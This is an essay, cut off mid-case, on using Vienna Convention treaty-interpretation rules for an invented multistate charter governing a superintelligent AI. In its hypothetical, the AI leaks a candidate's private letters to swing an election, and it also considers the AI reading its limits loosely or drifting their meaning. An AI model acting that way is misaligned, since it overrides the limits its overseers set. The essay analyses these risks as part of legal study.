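# Treaty interpretation under the Vienna Convention as a model for an AI charter agreed among many states

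## The Vienna rules and the kind of charter they would govern

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It may have almost any name (convention, charter, covenant, pact, exchange of notes) and may consist of one document or several. States that have signed a treaty often come to disagree about what its words mean. States wrote down international law's method for settling such disagreements in Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), known here as the Vienna rules. Under these rules, the reader gives the words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and may use the records of the negotiations as a supplementary aid.

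Courts and tribunals use this method on agreements about borders, trade, labour and war. It might also work for a charter, not yet in existence, in which many states would give powers to a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human being, and set limits to those powers. The system, here called the steward, would have to act on a text written by many governments. The question is whether the steward and the people who oversee it could use the Vienna rules to work out what such a charter requires.

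### How the Convention came about

Rules for reading treaties are old, but for most of their history they were muddled. *Goodnight Vienna*, a 2023 lecture by the international lawyer Weeramantry, traces them to the Greeks of about 700 BC and quotes Lord McNair, who in 1961 still described the subject as "a wilderness of conflicting decisions of tribunals and opinions of writers". Tribunals had at some point endorsed almost every maxim that national courts apply to statutes and contracts, so a government could usually find one to suit its case.

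The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that works to put international law into writing, took up the law of treaties in 1949 but approached interpretation warily. Pellet recalls in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention* that Sir Humphrey Waldock, who was then leading the work, warned that the topic could land the Commission in "great difficulties" because jurists differed so much in their approach. Two of Waldock's predecessors had doubted in their private writings that any general rules of interpretation existed. The Commission partly accepted these doubts in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), calling interpretation "to some extent an art, not an exact science".

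The Commission went ahead anyway, and its reasons bear directly on an AI charter. The duty to keep treaties (*pacta sunt servanda*) means little if each side may read its promises as it likes. Jurists also disagreed about how much authority the text should have, and the Commission thought it should take a position. Agreed rules of interpretation also help drafters, who can word a clause knowing how others will read it.

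The Commission adopted 75 draft articles in 1966. A United Nations conference met in Vienna in the springs of 1968 and 1969 and adopted the Convention on 22 May 1969. The conference left the articles on interpretation almost unchanged, despite a dispute in 1968 over drafting records. One of the few changes was to require that later practice show the parties' "agreement", where the draft had said "understanding".

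The Convention needed 35 ratifications or accessions to enter into force. Togo deposited the thirty-fifth on 28 December 1979, and the Convention took effect thirty days later, on 27 January 1980. The treaty register's page on the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists 118 parties, and the United Nations' notice *Seychelles* (2026) records another accession on 29 May 2026, bringing the total to 119. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified, and France, India and Indonesia are not listed at all.

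### Why the rules bind states that never joined

By its own terms, the Convention has a narrow reach. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, and under Article 4, the Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. If the Vienna rules had no other legal basis, they would not bind the United States, France or India in interpreting an AI charter, and they would not apply to any treaty concluded before 1980.

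The support comes from customary international law, the rules that bind states because states in general follow them and accept them as law. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention expressly allows for a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty as custom. In an advisory opinion of 21 May 2026 about a 1948 labour convention, the International Court of Justice (2026), the principal court of the United Nations, called it "well established" that Articles 31 to 33 reflect custom. It then applied those articles to the labour convention, which is 21 years older than they are.

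As proof, the Court cited three of its own earlier rulings, the oldest from 1994, but no survey of what governments do. The position has much other support. Pellet collects rulings to the same effect from the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the International Criminal Court and a series of arbitral tribunals, and observes that judges apply the rules even when the states in dispute have not ratified the Convention. The International Court treated the rules as custom in a 2002 case between Indonesia and Malaysia, and an arbitral tribunal relied on Article 31 in a 2004 case between the Netherlands and France, although neither Indonesia nor France is a party to the Convention. Some states took a similar view from the start. When Ecuador signed, it stated that wherever the Convention merely codifies existing law, that law covers older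 treaties too. Weeramantry, who has many criticisms of the Vienna rules, regards their customary status as beyond controversy.

The Vienna rules would therefore apply to an AI charter by default, regardless of which negotiating states had joined the Convention. They would probably apply even if the charter were not a treaty. According to Pellet, the same rules guide the interpretation of United Nations resolutions, unilateral declarations and informal "soft" agreements, with adjustments for the kind of document.

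### Three schools and one draft

Before 1966, jurists fell into three camps on how to interpret treaties. The first treated the text as the authentic record of what the parties wanted and tried to work out what it meant. The second looked for the parties' intentions as something separate from the text, and so made free use of negotiating records, known as *travaux préparatoires* or preparatory work. The third emphasized the treaty's purpose and was willing to accept readings based on it that went beyond the original intentions, or even departed from them, especially in large treaties open to many states.

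According to the International Law Commission, most jurists gave primacy to a treaty's text while allowing some role for intentions and purposes. The Commission agreed, and presumed that the text expresses what the parties intended. The interpreter's job is therefore to clarify what the text means, not to investigate the parties' intentions afresh.

The rival schools still influenced the rule. Its main sentence requires the reader to settle a word's ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. The parties' intention counts in more limited ways, through proof that they gave a word a special meaning, their later agreements, their conduct in applying the treaty, and, less directly, the negotiating records.

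The Commission gave two reasons for treating those records as secondary. The first is that everything in the main rule concerns the agreement when the parties put it into words or afterwards, whereas the records predate it. The second is that the records are in many cases "incomplete or misleading". For example, a delegate's speech in week two of a conference may reflect a position that the delegate had dropped by week six.

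### Articles 31 and 32, element by element

The core of the method is Article 31(1), a single 35-word sentence. The rest of Article 31 expands on it, and Article 32 allows interpreters to use supplementary evidence.

| Provision | Element | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31(1) | Good faith | Read honestly and reasonably, as someone who means to keep the bargain. |
| Article 31(1) | Ordinary meaning | Begin with what the words would normally convey. |
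| Article 31(1) and (2) | Context | Read each term with the whole treaty, including its preamble and annexes, and with side documents from the time of its conclusion that all the parties made or accepted. |
| Article 31(1) | Object and purpose | Read each term in the light of what the treaty as a whole is meant to achieve. |
| Article 31(3)(a) | Subsequent agreement | Take account of any later agreement between the parties on how to read or apply the treaty. |
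| Article 31(3)(b) | Subsequent practice | Take account of later conduct under the treaty, if it establishes that the parties agree on a meaning. |
| Article 31(3)(c) | Other rules of international law | Take account of other relevant law that applies between the parties. |
| Article 31(4) | Special meaning | Give a term an unusual meaning only on proof that the parties intended one. |
| Article 32 | Supplementary means | Use preparatory work and the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion to confirm a reading, or to settle one that Article 31 leaves ambiguous, obscure, or manifestly absurd or unreasonable. |

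Article 33 covers treaties written in several languages, as an AI charter almost certainly would be. Each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails, and readers presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If the versions differ and applying Articles 31 and 32 does not resolve the difference, the reader adopts the meaning that best reconciles them, taking into account the treaty's object and purpose.

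Of the two main articles, Article 31 is mandatory throughout ("shall") and Article 32 is permissive ("may"). An interpreter therefore makes a legal error by ignoring a later agreement between the parties, but not necessarily by leaving the negotiating records unread.

### A single combined operation

Article 31 does not rank the elements it lists, and an interpreter is not meant to stop at the first one that gives a clear answer. When some governments feared in the 1960s that others would read the order of its paragraphs as a ranking, the International Law Commission replied that it had in mind a "single combined operation". The interpreter throws every element present in the case "into the crucible", and their interaction produces the legally relevant reading. The Commission used the singular in the heading "General rule of interpretation" for this reason. The paragraphs follow a logical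 order, starting with the text and moving outwards, but later agreements and practice are not inferior to the elements listed before them.

The International Criminal Court held in 2014, in a passage that Pellet reproduces, that Article 31 sets no hierarchy among its elements and no order for examining them. A plausible dictionary meaning is therefore provisional until the interpreter has checked it against the context, the treaty's purpose and whatever the parties have since agreed. Any of these may lead the interpreter to reconsider the words.

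This is in some tension with the priority of the text. Weeramantry recounts that, in a case between Libya and Chad, the International Court said interpretation must rest "above all" on the text, which sounds much like a ranking. The two positions are compatible if the text is what is being interpreted and the other elements are ways of finding out what it means. An interpreter can then use purpose only to choose among meanings that the words can bear.

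The rule does not give one certain answer to every question. According to a textbook on investment arbitration cited by Weeramantry, both sides in a dispute usually rely on the Vienna rules, which is a sign of how flexible the rules are. Waldock himself thought that all rules of interpretation are somewhat like guidelines. The Vienna rules do fix which materials count, which of them the reader must consider, and who has to prove an unusual meaning. Two readers who follow the rules can still disagree, but they will be working from the same evidence.

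### Many authors and one reader

Perhaps a hundred or more states would write the charter, and it would be addressed to one AI system, the steward. The steward would not be a party, which keeps the charter within the Convention, since the Convention covers treaties between states. If the steward signed, the agreement would fall outside the Convention, although Article 3 would still allow the same rules to apply to it as customary law. Under Article 26 a treaty binds its parties, so a clause beginning "The Steward shall" would legally oblige the states to build and run a system that behaves accordingly. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different arrangement, in which an AI agent obeys the state that deploys it and refuses only those actions that would breach a named treaty.

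Pellet points out that in international law the author of a rule is nearly always also its addressee, guarantor and interpreter. States write treaties for themselves. A government that reads a clause too generously in its own favour must expect its neighbours to do the same, which gives it some reason to read honestly. A steward that wrote none of the rules, made no promises and has no treaty rights of its own to lose does not have that reason.

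The documents that guide AI systems today come from a much simpler situation than a charter among many states, because each has one author. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, which states how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. When experience shows that a passage works badly, the company can rewrite it without another signatory's consent. OpenAI (October 2026) did this in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised the document around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The company also trains the model that is to follow the document, so it can correct a misreading through training.

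States could not revise a charter so easily. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the Convention, parties amend a treaty by agreement, and unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that does not join it. A steward could end up working for 120 states under a new text and 20 under the old one.

When a text has a single author, we can ask what the author meant. We can also ask a company, because it has ways of deciding its position even when its members disagree. A hundred governments have no common mind to consult. They may have accepted the same phrase for opposite reasons, and sometimes they choose a phrase precisely because each can interpret it in its own way. Some were also absent when the text was written. Of the Vienna Convention's 119 parties, only 30 signed and then ratified it; the other 89 joined by accession or succession. Two of those 89, Kyrgyzstan and Timor-Leste,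 were not independent states in 1969, so they could not have intended anything when the conference settled the wording of Article 31. Nor have all the parties accepted quite the same terms, since China, Russia and several others entered reservations to the Convention's article on compulsory dispute settlement.

The Vienna rules address this difficulty by basing interpretation on the text, to which every party consented, whether early or late. A latecomer, a judge or an AI system can investigate what the text means by reading it in good faith and in light of its context and purpose, without a theory of what a hundred delegations privately hoped for. If the parties share an intention that the words fail to show, they can establish it through a later agreement or a consistent practice, which the reader must then take into account.

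### An invented charter

The following charter is an invented example for testing the method. No state has proposed it, and a real one would be much longer.

> Preamble: "Determined to preserve peace and to keep humanity in charge of its own future"
>
> Article 1: "The Steward shall prevent catastrophic harm to the peoples of the Parties."
>
> Article 2: "The Steward shall not interfere in the political life of any Party."
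>
> Article 3: "The Steward may take such measures as it considers necessary for the purposes of Article 1."

Suppose the steward concludes, on good evidence, that a candidate about to win an election in one of the charter's member states will start a nuclear war. The steward could prevent this by releasing the candidate's private correspondence a week before the vote.

The three older schools would have handled the case differently. A reader who cared only about purpose might approve the release to "preserve peace" or forbid it to "keep humanity in charge of its own future", since the preamble names both aims and does not rank them. A reader looking for the parties' intentions would go to the negotiating records, and might find that some delegations wanted Article 2 to be absolute while others voted for it on the understanding that Article 3 would override it. A strict reader of the text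 would observe that Article 2 contains no exception and that Article 3 contains no limit except the steward's own judgement. The words "as it considers necessary" make Article 3 a self-judging clause, which lets the actor decide whether the condition for acting is met.

Under the Vienna rules, the steward could not rely on Article 3 alone, however clear its words look, because their context includes Article 2 and the preamble, with its second aim as well as its first. The steward would have to find a reading of "such measures" that it could defend in good faith in light of all of these together. It would first have to settle the ordinary meaning of "interfere" and "political life".

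## Ordinary meaning in context

English speakers use "interfere" in at least two ways. Someone who interferes in a neighbour's marriage meddles in it, whether or not they do damage. A radio signal that interferes with another signal disrupts it. In the first sense, the steward would interfere in an election if it released a candidate's letters in order to change the result. In the second sense it might not, because true information arguably serves the purpose of an election by helping voters choose. Both meanings are ordinary, so the requirement in Article 31(1) to give a word its ordinary meaning does not by itself decide between them.

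### More than a dictionary entry

The Vienna rules are applied together as a single operation, so a word's ordinary meaning depends on its context. Waldock, an expert adviser at the Vienna conference, told delegates that the International Law Commission had never meant to suggest that words have a "dictionary" or intrinsic meaning. Gardiner (2015) quotes this statement in *Treaty Interpretation* and calls the reader's first impression of a word a "very fleeting starting point".

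Dictionaries help establish what a word can mean, but they rarely settle which meaning applies, because their compilers try to list every meaning. Gardiner mentions a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea who looked up "bond" and found twelve meanings in one dictionary and fourteen in another, including a kind of paper. The judge needed the context, a dispute over the release of an arrested ship, to rule out nearly all of them.

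Dörr (2012), in *General rule of interpretation*, defines the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms by the usage of a person reasonably informed about the treaty's subject, rather than that of any layman. The context includes even the treaty's title and commas. Dörr gives the example of a case between El Salvador and Honduras, whose agreement asked the judges to "delimit" the land frontier but only to "determine the legal situation" of the islands and the sea. The judges concluded from this difference in wording that the two states had not authorized them to draw a boundary at sea.

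A party's private understanding of a term is not part of the term's ordinary meaning. If a government votes for the charter believing that "interfere" means "rig the count", but tells nobody, the charter still binds that government to the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Special meanings and who must prove them

Under Article 31(4), the interpreter gives a word a special meaning "if it is established that the parties so intended". The clearest proof is a definition in the treaty itself. Some members of the International Law Commission thought the paragraph unnecessary, since the context usually makes a technical meaning clear, and that meaning is then the ordinary one in that treaty. Others wanted it as a reminder that whoever relies on a special meaning must prove it.

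These members relied on a 1933 case in which Norway argued that "Greenland", in several older documents, meant only the colonised parts of the island. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, held that the word's ordinary meaning was the whole island, as shown on maps, and that a state claiming a different meaning had to prove it, which Norway failed to do.

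Villiger (2009), in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, disagrees with the Commission's members about the burden of proof. Villiger reads Article 31(4) as merely recalling that the parties are free to choose their own meanings, so an interpreter establishes a special meaning in the same way as an ordinary one. The disagreement matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the Commission's members would then keep the ordinary meaning, whereas Villiger's reading supplies no default. The 1933 ruling supports the Commission's members, and so does the word "established", which is hard to explain if no party has the burden of establishing the special meaning.

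A default to ordinary meaning would be valuable in an AI charter because the steward could probably construct a plausible technical meaning for almost any word that constrained it. Under the default, the steward would also have to prove that the parties shared that meaning.

### A commitment the United States did not intend

A dispute over internet gambling shows how little a state's private intention counts. Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American laws that allegedly amounted to an effective ban on the business (Irwin and Weiler 2008). The outcome depended on whether the United States had promised to open this market. Each WTO member has a schedule that lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. The American schedule included "Other recreational services (except sporting)" and, under limits on market access for those services when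 supplied from abroad, said "None". The United States argued that "sporting" includes gambling, so the words in brackets excluded it.

The panel that first heard the case consulted 13 dictionary definitions and found that the ordinary meaning of "sporting" does not include gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panel rulings, called this approach "too mechanical". All the definitions linked the word to sports, but some also linked it to betting, often only in the phrase "a sporting man" or as a term of disapproval. The panel had also relied on the French and Spanish equivalents, even though the American schedule was authentic only in English. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have accepted that "sporting" can have either meaning and then asked which one it had in this schedule.

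The context supplied several clues. A service can fall under only one heading of a schedule, since a country could otherwise promise to open a market under one heading and keep it closed under another. Other members' schedules are part of the same treaty, and several of those countries had mentioned gambling by name, mostly to exclude it. Others had used United Nations classification codes under which "sporting services" do not include gambling. The United States could not point to any schedule in which sporting services clearly included gambling. Its fallback, that gambling belonged under a residual heading called "Other", contradicted its main argument.

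All this made the American reading look weak, but the Appellate Body still found the phrase ambiguous. The treaty's purpose, which included clear and predictable commitments, did not resolve the ambiguity, so the Appellate Body turned to the drafting papers, which placed gambling under "other recreational services". The United States was therefore bound to open its market.

American officials protested that they had never intended this, according to the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale. The Appellate Body answered that a schedule, though it states one country's commitments, is an agreement among all the members, and that interpreters look for their common intention. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *GATS and Gambling* quotes the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who advised every member to reread its schedule and renegotiate where necessary. The United States chose to withdraw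 its gambling commitments, which *The European Commission's Report on U.S. Gambling Measures* (2009) already describes as former ones.

Irwin and Weiler accuse the Appellate Body of "a textual fetish and a policy phobia", mainly because of how it read another clause in the same case. The complaint is partly fair here too, since a large market depended on one word in brackets. But if a state could escape a promise by testifying to its own intentions, the other members could not rely on any schedule. The same principle would protect the parties to a charter from one another, because the steward could not adopt its most powerful sponsor's account of what "interfere" was supposed to mean unless the other parties shared it.

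### Why "national origin" does not cover nationality

In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates barred Qataris from entering the country and ordered those already there to leave. Qatar sued under the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which covers distinctions based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin". The Emirates had singled people out by their current nationality, so the case could go ahead only if "national origin" included current nationality.

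In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the International Court of Justice decided that "national origin" in the convention against racial discrimination does not include current nationality. The judges began with the word "origin", which refers to a tie a person has from birth, whereas nationality is a legal status that a state grants and that can change during a person's life. The neighbouring words supported this reading, since race, colour and descent are also things people are born with.

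The judges then looked at the rest of the article. Its second paragraph excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from the convention. Such distinctions are common in immigration law, and excluding them would be odd if the convention also prohibited different treatment by nationality. The convention's aim of ending racial discrimination did not change the judges' reading, and they found that the drafting records confirmed that reading.

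Qatar also had arguments from the text. The third paragraph of the same article protects a state's nationality laws only if they do not discriminate against "any particular nationality", which suggests that the drafters had considered measures aimed at one country's citizens. The American Society of International Law reports that the judges, reading the same few lines, split eleven to six.

The committee of experts that monitors the convention had taken a broader view. In general guidance from 2004, it treated distinctions based on citizenship as discriminatory unless they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate to it. Stanculescu's *Nationality vs. National Origin* notes that the committee also accepted jurisdiction over a parallel complaint by Qatar. The Court had held in 2010 that it should give great weight to the views of a similar committee but did not have to follow them. In Qatar's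 case, it said it had carefully considered the experts' position but reached a different conclusion by applying the customary rules of interpretation.

That explains little, because the Court did not identify a mistake in the committee's reasoning. But the committee had started by asking whether a distinction was justified in light of the convention's aims, while the Court first asked what "national origin" could mean in that list and article, and did not let the aims broaden that meaning. If states set up an expert body to comment on an AI charter, its opinions would deserve attention, but under this ruling they could not replace a reading of the charter's words.

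### Meaning at what date?

A charter might be in force long enough for the meanings of its words to change. The International Law Commission's 1964 draft tied interpretation to the international law in force when the parties concluded the treaty. The Commission dropped this rule in 1966 because it covered only part of the problem. It thought that the relevant date depended on what the parties intended, and that reading the term in good faith would normally reveal that date. According to Dörr, interpreters now use a term's meaning at the time of conclusion unless the parties chose a generic term, one broad enough for its content to change.

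The leading case is *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2009. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate the San Juan, a river belonging to Nicaragua, for purposes of "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word covered only trade in goods, not services such as carrying tourists. The Court held that "comercio" was a generic term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, and presumed that the parties had expected its meaning to evolve. Tourist boats could therefore use the river, but police boats could not, because policing is not commerce even in the modern sense.

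"Political life" is just as generic, and the charter has no end date, so the phrase would probably come to cover forms of politics that its drafters had never seen. Unlike in the San Juan case, though, the party being limited could change the meaning of the words. If billions of people talk to the steward every day, its own way of using "interfere" could gradually become everyone's, and the limit on the steward could loosen without anyone intending it. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the terms keep the meaning they had on the day of signature, but the charter would then adapt less well to new kinds of politics.

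### Several languages, one treaty

Comparing a treaty's language versions can help an interpreter. When the International Court of Justice interpreted the phrase "which is not settled" in a case between Georgia and Russia, the French version used the future perfect, which reinforced the idea that the states must first have tried to settle their dispute. But the International Law Commission observed that few multilingual treaties are free of discrepancies. In a 2004 case about consular rights, the Court found that dictionaries gave diverse meanings for "without delay" in the treaty's different languages, so it had to look elsewhere.

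Article 33 deals with treaties whose language versions differ in meaning, and *LaGrand* (2001) shows how it applies. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death, although American officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. After one brother was executed, Germany turned to the International Court of Justice. On 3 March 1999 the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep the other brother, Walter LaGrand, alive while the case was pending. Arizona executed him the same day. Germany argued that the United States had violated a binding order, but the United States replied that such orders had no binding force.

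The Court's power to make these orders comes from Article 41 of its Statute. The English text refers to measures "which ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text has "doivent être prises" ("must be taken"). The two versions are equally authentic, and the parties to the Statute had not agreed that one should prevail. The Court therefore looked for the meaning that best reconciled them in light of the Statute's object and purpose. It found that the Statute's purpose is to let the Court settle disputes by binding decisions, and that Article 41, as Dörr quotes the ruling, is there to prevent the Court "from being hampered in the exercise of its functions". Orders that states could ignore would not prevent this, so the orders are binding.

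The Court was ruling on its own powers and chose the stronger version, which is a reason for some caution. Still, its reasoning does not depend on a preference for French, because "ought" can express a duty, while "doivent" is much harder to read as a mere suggestion.

### "Interfere" and "political life"

Article 2 of the invented charter forbids the steward to interfere in a party's political life. Elections, campaigns and public debate are part of a state's political life on any reading, but the meaning of "interfere" is harder to determine.

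People usually interfere *with* a thing when they obstruct it and *in* a thing when they meddle, so the word "in" in Article 2 suggests meddling. Usage among informed readers also supports this reading. When Russian intelligence officers leaked emails stolen from the US Democratic Party in 2016, American officials called this election interference, although the emails were largely genuine. Nothing in Article 2 limits the ban to false information.

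A party that wanted a narrower ban could argue from international law that "interfere" requires coercion, which releasing letters does not involve. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that coercion is the essence of unlawful intervention by one state in another's affairs. But the charter's drafters wrote "interfere" when they could have written "intervene" or "coerce". A party claiming that they meant "interfere" in the narrower sense would be arguing for a special meaning and, on the better view, would have to prove that meaning.

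The context also rules out a very broad reading of "interfere". Article 1 requires the steward to prevent catastrophic harm, which it can hardly do without ever affecting politics. If it warns a city that a dam is about to fail, the mayor may lose the next election. If "interfere" covered every political effect, the steward would breach Article 2 whenever it did its job in public. A reading that fits both articles would cover acts directed at the political process, but not the political side effects of other acts.

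On that reading, releasing the letters is interference, because the steward would be publishing private material a week before the vote to get a different result. This is true even though the letters are accurate and the motive is good. Whether Article 3 still permits the release depends on how the three articles fit together, which the ordinary meaning of "interfere" cannot settle.

In other cases, context gives reasons for and against calling the steward's act interference but does not settle the question. A voter might ask the steward directly whether the candidate plans a war. An honest answer could swing the vote if enough people asked, and a refusal could be just as revealing. The steward might also hand the letters to the country's own election authority and let it decide.

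When a term's ordinary meaning is unclear, an interpreter should admit to doing something other than finding it. The International Court of Justice once had to locate a border that an 1890 treaty placed in the "main channel" of the river Chobe. Scientific works variously defined the main channel as the widest, the deepest or the most navigable. Judge Higgins agreed with the outcome but wrote that the Court was not discovering "a mythical 'ordinary meaning'" but applying a general term, chosen long ago, to a situation that people now understood much better. The steward would often be in the same position. Researchers have begun to test how well language models judge ordinary meaning, but in such cases there may be no settled usage for a model to identify.

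### What definitions and six languages would change

The drafters could settle the case of the letters with a definition such as "'Interfere' includes publishing accurate information with the aim of changing the result of an election." This would make the meaning plain to the steward and anyone checking its conduct, and nobody would need to prove a special meaning.

However, the definition would add new words to argue about. The steward might claim that its aim was to prevent a war and that the election result was only a means. Detail in one place also gives more weight to omissions elsewhere, as the United States discovered when other countries' schedules mentioned gambling and its own did not. If the charter defined interference in elections at length but did not mention party congresses or coups, a reader could infer that the drafters cared less about those. "Political life" would be even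 harder to define, because states with competitive elections and states without them would have to agree on its meaning.

A charter negotiated at the United Nations would probably have six authentic languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Some of these versions might help with interpretation. The French text of the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations forbids diplomats to "s'immiscer" in the host country's affairs where the English has "interfere", and the French verb clearly suggests meddling. Using the same verb in the charter's French text would strengthen the reading of Article 2 that covers the letters.

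Suppose instead that one of the six versions used a verb meaning "obstruct". One solution would be to keep only the meaning that all the versions share, and in 1924 the Permanent Court adopted the more limited reading in a case about Britain's obligations in Palestine. The International Law Commission refused to make this a general rule because the right approach depends on the nature of the treaty. Such a rule would be dangerous for an AI charter. Article 2 limits the steward, so every narrower reading of "interfere" would give the steward more freedom, and a single loose translation could permit the release of the letters.

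The parties could avoid this by agreeing on which version prevails. The Commission also raised the question of whether the prevailing version applies as soon as the texts differ at all or only after an attempt to reconcile them, and tribunals have differed on this. The charter would need to specify this too, because a steward that consulted only the prevailing text would miss anything the other five versions might clarify.

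## Object and purpose, and how far they can carry a reading

The phrase "object and purpose" in Article 31(1) comes from the French version of a 1951 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which referred to "l'objet et le but" of the Genocide Convention. Dörr explains that, taken literally, the *objet* is the rights and duties a treaty creates, and the *but* is the result the parties hope to get from them. A treaty against river pollution might have a ban on certain chemicals as its object and clean water as its purpose. In practice, interpreters merge the two and ask what the parties want the treaty as a whole to achieve.

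### How tribunals find a purpose

Some treaties list their purposes in an article, as the United Nations Charter does in Article 1, but more often the parties put their aims in the preamble. The title can also help. When the International Court had to decide how broadly to read "commerce" in a treaty of friendship between Iran and the United States, it took the words "economic relations" in the title as a sign that the broader reading was right. It also compared the treaty with other friendship treaties to see what this one was for. Sometimes the type of treaty is enough. States make boundary treaties to settle a frontier for good, so a reader may presume that purpose even if the preamble does not mention it.

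An interpreter usually has to read all of a treaty's substantive provisions to be reasonably sure of its purpose. Dörr admits that intuition and common sense also play a part. Good faith limits both, because an interpreter may not bring back an aim that the drafters refused to include.

A treaty's purpose can only help to choose among meanings that its words allow. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that interpreters use purpose to clarify a text, "not to provide independent sources of meaning that contradict the clear text". Harvard Law School published a draft convention in 1935 that would instead have put a treaty's general purpose first and treated its history, its drafting records and the parties' later conduct as ways of finding that purpose. By contrast, Sorel and Boré Eveno (2011), in *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention*, describe the goal of Article 31 as a reading that is obvious,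 logical and effective.

### Effectiveness

The principle of effectiveness, known by the Latin maxim *ut res magis valeat quam pereat*, means roughly that a text should work rather than fail. If a treaty has two possible readings and only one lets it have its proper effect, the interpreter chooses that one. The International Law Commission derived this rule from Article 31(1) itself. Parties who agree to a clause in good faith expect it to do something, and the treaty's purpose shows what they expect. In one of its first cases, the International Court refused to accept that a provision two states had negotiated was "devoid of purport or effect".

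Lawyers disagree about how strong the principle is. Dörr holds that it excludes any reading that makes part of a treaty superfluous or reduces its practical effect. Miles (2025), in *Implied Terms In Treaties*, argues that in its modern form it only stops a treaty's terms from failing altogether. Suppose a treaty lets inspectors visit a laboratory "regularly". Under either version, a reading that allows no visits is wrong. The stronger version might also favour monthly visits over yearly ones, because they would catch more cheating. Miles's version fits better with how states negotiate. They often agree to pursue an aim only up to a point, and a reader who always chooses the most effective meaning would remove the limits they bargained for.

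### A right of access to a court

Sidney Golder was serving fifteen years for robbery in an English prison when a riot broke out in October 1969. An officer hesitantly named him as one of the attackers, but admitted within a fortnight that he was unsure. Golder wanted to sue the officer for libel and asked the Home Secretary for permission to consult a solicitor. The Home Secretary refused.

Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone, "in the determination of his civil rights and obligations", to a fair and public hearing by an independent tribunal within a reasonable time. In *Case of Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the British government argued that this guarantee covers only the conduct of cases already before a court and gives nobody a right to start one. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the article does not expressly state a right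 of access to a court, but found by nine votes to three that it contains one.

The judges followed the Vienna rules, although the Vienna Convention was not yet in force, and began with the text. The French version gives people the right to have their "cause" heard. The word can mean a lawsuit, but it can also mean the interests someone wants to defend, which exist before any lawsuit. The English phrase "in the determination of" could also mean "wherever someone is determining". So the wording could be read to include a right of access.

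The government replied that two other articles of the Convention expressly provide for recourse to a court, so the omission from Article 6 looked deliberate. It added that reading the right into Article 6 would make those articles superfluous. The judges answered that the three articles deal with different matters. One of the two requires only a remedy before a "national authority", which need not be a court.

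The judges based their argument about purpose on the preamble, in which the governments refer to their common heritage of "the rule of law". They conceded that this does not make the rule of law part of the Convention's object and purpose. But belief in it was one of the governments' reasons for making the Convention, and the judges thought that a reader in good faith should bear it in mind. They could hardly conceive of the rule of law in civil matters without access to the courts. They also relied on the general principle of law that people must be able to bring a civil claim before a judge. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention allows interpreters to consider such principles.

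The judges' last argument was from effectiveness. On the British reading, a state could abolish its civil courts without breaching Article 6, because the article would apply only to trials that took place. A guarantee of a fair and speedy hearing does not help someone who cannot get a hearing. The judges concluded that access to a court is "inherent" in the right to a fair hearing, and denied that they were forcing new obligations on states.

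Judge Fitzmaurice thought the majority in Golder had come close to "judicial legislation". He agreed that the Home Secretary had violated Golder's right to respect for his correspondence, but insisted that whether the European Convention ought to include a right of access to a court was a separate matter from whether it did. In his view, the majority had read the right into the Convention, partly from general considerations outside Article 6 and partly from inferences that the article supposedly required. He also doubted that anyone had denied Golder access to a court, because Golder could still have sued after his release. Fitzmaurice was not hostile to effectiveness as such, since he had listed it among six major principles that he drew from the International Court's case law of the 1950s.

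The other two dissenters added arguments from the text. Judge Verdross accepted that the Convention presupposes access to courts, just as it presupposes that states have legislatures, but argued that it guarantees only the rights it defines. In his view, states that had agreed to outside supervision of those rights should be able to rely on the limits of that supervision. Judge Zekia observed that the drafters had carefully attached restrictions to other rights but none to a right of access, so if Article 6 contained such a right it would be absolute, which nobody wanted. The majority avoided this result by holding that the right also has implied limits. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because the majority needed a second unwritten rule to make the first one workable.

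### A procedure that three governments blocked

A quarter of a century earlier, the International Court had refused to repair a treaty procedure that had plainly failed. After the Second World War, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed peace treaties that required them to respect human rights. Several of the victorious powers accused them of violations and asked for the commissions that the treaties prescribed for such disputes. Each commission was to have one representative from each side and a third member chosen by both, and its majority decisions would be binding. If the sides could not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one.

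The three governments refused to appoint their own representatives, even after the Court advised in March 1950 that they were obliged to do so. The United Nations General Assembly had foreseen this and had asked whether the Secretary-General could then appoint the third member, so that a commission of two could decide the dispute.

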